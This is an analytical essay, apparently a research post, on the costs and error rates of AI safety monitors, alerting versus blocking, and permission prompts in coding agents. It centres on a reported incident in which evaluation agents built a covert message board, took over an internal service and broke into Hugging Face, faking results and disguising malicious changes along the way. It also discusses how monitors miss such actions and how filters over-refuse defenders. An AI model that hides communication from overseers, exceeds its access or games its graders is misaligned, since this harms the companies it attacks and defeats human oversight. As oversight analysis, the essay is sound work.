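If the monitor only alerts, people have to review the alerts. At five minutes each, a day's alerts take 417 hours, a full day's work for 52 people. A team of five can check 480 of them. If the team picks them at random, it will find on average fewer than one of the nine real ones each day, so the company will detect about 9 percent of harmful actions even though the monitor flags 90 percent. Habituation will probably reduce that further, because the reviewers will have dismissed hundreds of false alarms before they reach a real one.

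The team could do better with a less sensitive monitor. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the detection rate to 60 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.05 percent. The monitor then raises about 506 alerts a day, six of them real. Five reviewers can check nearly all of these alerts, so they would find between five and six harmful actions a day instead of roughly one.

A blocking monitor doesn't need anyone to read its alerts, so the more sensitive setting may suit it better. Each day, that setting stops three more harmful actions than the higher threshold does, but also about 4,500 more harmless ones, or 1,500 for each extra harmful action. If a wrongful block costs a dollar because the agent tries another way, the sensitive setting is worthwhile when a harmful action does more than 1,500 dollars of damage on average. If a wrongful block costs 50 dollars because it interrupts an engineer, the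 damage has to exceed 75,000 dollars.

### The alert of June 27

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. When a security tool raised an alert on June 27, 2026, responders found the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue. Too many false alarms can't explain what happened, because people read the alerts.

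A second alert came on July 5, after the agents had crashed the internal service that hosted the board. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes it had found before resuming the evaluations. By July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations only after a third alert, on July 19. A day later, it realised that its own agents might be behind the intrusion, which Hugging Face had made public on July 16.

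The responders had correctly identified the source of the first alert. The run continued by default, and stopping it required someone to decide that the activity was serious. That was probably hard to argue, since a test of hacking ability naturally produces signs of hacking. A hold would have kept the run stopped until someone could explain how the agents were exchanging messages and show that they could no longer do so.

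Holding that one run might not have prevented the break-in, though, because the attack on Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI started on or after July 7. By then, the company had briefly paused its cybersecurity evaluations and restarted them with fixes for the faults it knew about. In late May, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know about the board or its significance. If they had known, they could have refused to restart the evaluations until they were sure that the agents couldn't communicate with each other.

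The sighting in May was perhaps the best opportunity to intervene, because OpenAI was then training new research models, including the one that later led the attack. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Agents trained in that period set up a new message board in July, after OpenAI's repairs had wiped the first.

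Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation, so they made no findings on why staff let the run continue in June, and the only public account of that decision is OpenAI's.

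### Judging the response afterwards

On August 26, OpenAI published two slightly different assessments of its staff's response. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took the harsher view, reporting that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs.

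It is easy to justify saying that staff should have intervened on July 5, when responders had evidence that agents had taken over an internal service. The June 27 decision to continue is harder to judge without knowing how many similar alerts the same staff had cleared that spring without harm. If there had been only one or two, the decision looks careless, but if there had been fifty, a rule that stopped the run at every such alert would have interrupted fifty evaluations before it prevented any harm.

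OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes as it works. OpenAI had monitors of this kind before the incident but didn't run them on these evaluations, so part of the failure was a lack of coverage.

The estimate of a day's warning may be too favourable, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same behaviour when it reviewed old records. If the current system includes those improvements, it should detect this incident. A harder test would use incidents its designers had never seen and also count how often the system paged staff about harmless runs. Even a timely page wouldn't have been enough without a rule about what to do next, since the alert on June 27 came two weeks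 before the break-in.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert or pause the activity. If they are still unsure by then, they must pause it, which reverses the default that applied in June. The monitoring system pages staff day or night and should notify them within 30 minutes of finding the activity, so the activity may continue for an hour after it is found before staff pause it.

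The rule is close to a hold, but the agents keep working while staff investigate, and a person has to carry out the pause. In September, an agent in training kept going for two and a half hours after a person had begun checking an alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page soon enough. Eventually, it wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

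In July, an hour's delay would probably have been acceptable, because the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running their first commands on Hugging Face's systems to broad control over several parts of them. But an hour is far too long if the harmful action is a single command that deletes something.

The monitoring overhead is roughly 20 percent but varies a good deal between types of work, according to OpenAI. To limit it, the system starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it writes, and uses slower, more resource-intensive investigators only when the detectors find something. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose.

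OpenAI won't pass the cost of its safety monitoring on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitors a quarter of its computing, for example, the 20 percent overhead comes to 5 percent of the total.

False alarms also interrupt research. If the system sent ten severe false alarms a day and the teams could dismiss nine in time, one run a day would stop unnecessarily. Researchers would soon press for a less sensitive monitor or a longer deadline. The rule is therefore likely to last only if severe false alarms are rare or quick to recognise.

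### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may detect a plan before the model acts on it. But Fortune (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's real motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their chain of thought.

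The agents that attacked Hugging Face were often frank in their reasoning. One noted that using a leaked credential against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal of finding a solution. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined expressed clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent of the records contained some faked results. The agents wanted to deceive the program that scored their work but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. The records could have misled a monitor that saw only the recorded actions in places where they did not mislead one that read the reasoning.

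But an agent's stated reasons can also mislead a monitor that reads them. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the records and found that its analysis often uncritically favoured the agent. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier checks the agent's actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Including those made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. But without them, it can't detect a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. Anthropic considers monitors that read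 reasoning and monitors that read only actions complementary, and a company could reasonably use a reasoning monitor to raise alerts and an action monitor to block actions.

### What it costs to filter answers

A monitor that reads everything uses computing power whether it then alerts or blocks. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which screened conversations with Claude for jailbreaks, increased computing use by 23.7 percent, according to Anthropic. That is close to OpenAI's estimate for a system that mainly alerts. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38 percent of harmless questions. In a public contest to defeat them, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different questions.

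*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the first system's successor, acknowledges that these drawbacks made the original hard to use in practice. Unlike the older system, which examined Claude's answers in isolation, the new one considers them together with the rest of the conversation. It first screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute, then sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. It also uses simple detectors that read the model's internal activity.

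The new system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. It needed one-fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline. That baseline was a classifier of the new, conversation-reading type rather than the first-generation system, so the new system's overhead is not necessarily one-fortieth of the earlier 23.7 percent. The researchers red-teamed the new system for more than 1,700 hours and report that it is also harder to defeat than the first-generation system.

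A better design reduced both false alarms and missed dangers here, although overseers often have to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. A developer that finds a filter too burdensome should therefore look for a better filter before settling for one that only raises alerts. Even with a better filter, people who are wrongly refused may have no way to appeal. A student with a legitimate question about a toxin, for example, may never learn which word set off the filter.

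### Replacing the permission prompt

Before auto mode, Claude Code's users could block its actions themselves but seldom did. Anthropic originally reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after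 they had answered 50 or more requests.

In this experiment, the testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed. If a tired human and the classifier had both checked each command, and either could have blocked it, they would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The testers weren't risking their own files, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product. But its records of real use suggest that people use a veto when the question seems worth their attention. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests to take individual actions.

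Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using an AI model to grade the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working customer database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

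A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skips permission requests, and auto mode gives those users an additional safeguard. Anthropic wrote that the first version was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each request. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

A wrongful block in auto mode usually causes very little disruption. The classifier returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The user gets a request for approval only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In the worked example, this makes a false alarm cost about $1 instead of $50. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

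OpenAI built a similar system for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent could work freely. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of them and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

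At a million actions a day, the same proportions would leave people with 300 questions to answer, compared with 72,000 under manual approval. Most of the reduction comes from checking only the actions that cross a boundary and from letting the agent recover from a refusal on its own. But the reviewer would miss harm that an agent did inside the restricted area. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that attackers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

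### How often the blocking monitors are wrong

In the first version of auto mode's classifier, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviewed only the flagged actions and cut the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent, but it also wrongly cleared some overeager actions, raising the share that got through from 6.6 percent to 17 percent. If a second check did equally well on the 5,009 daily alerts in the worked example, it would leave about 235 false alarms and eight of the nine real ones, which three people could read in a day.

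The error rates vary enormously from one test to another.

| Monitor and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first version: real actions by Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, first version: simulated data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Auto mode, August 2026: commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
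| Auto mode, August 2026: Apollo Research's simulated attacks | 7%, down from 12% | Not measured |
| Auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6: vague instructions | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| OpenAI's Auto-review: simulated overeager actions, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The 17 percent comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. For the later result, Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught.

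The 81 percent figure comes from a study by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The researchers gave Claude Code routine jobs, such as cleaning up old versions of code or cancelling a task, and varied how precise the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions. Some of these may never have reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the user's project without checking them.

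Vague instructions are hard for the classifier because it has to judge what the user agreed to, as well as whether the action is dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its own misses, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but had too readily inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The commands in the experiment with paid testers were clearly dangerous, so the 89 percent detection rate is a poor guide to requests like this one.

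A company that uses such a monitor could reduce these misses by requiring clear permission for anything irreversible. The agent would ask more questions, but only about actions where a wrong guess could do lasting damage. Anthropic has a stricter rule for sending code or secrets to outsiders. The classifier should never approve this, even if the user asks, so a user who wants it done has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

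### Harmless work that monitors stop

The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many blocks were correct. Gusto, a company that makes payroll software, found that about 10 percent of its auto mode sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one refusal. Gusto would have to check a sample of its refusals to estimate how many were justified.

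Some wrongful blocks occur because the monitor lacks information about the organisation. Uploading code to an unfamiliar server could be theft or an ordinary backup. Anthropic lets companies list the code repositories, storage and websites they trust, so that the monitor stops blocking routine internal work. The list takes effort to maintain, and each addition also makes the monitor less likely to block harmful actions there.

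Another approach is to let the user lift the block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works on its own for long periods. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely, and the user can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. A pause loses little work, but the user who clears the alarm also wants the job finished, so for the most dangerous actions it would be safer to have someone else decide.

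People who investigate attacks are especially likely to be blocked, because they have to ask about the same techniques that attackers use. When METR and Redwood Research began analysing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's cybersecurity filters hindered them. OpenAI then gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, which METR called "crucial for our work". The investigators could get the block lifted because they were in OpenAI's offices at its invitation, but an outside company under attack might not know whom to contact.

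A filter that refuses to help a company defend itself can send that company to a competitor's model, while determined attackers look for a way round the filter. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its defence, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, though refusals may not be why it chose that model. Developers could refuse fewer defenders by approving security teams at banks and hosting companies in advance, so that they wouldn't have to apply for access during a break-in.
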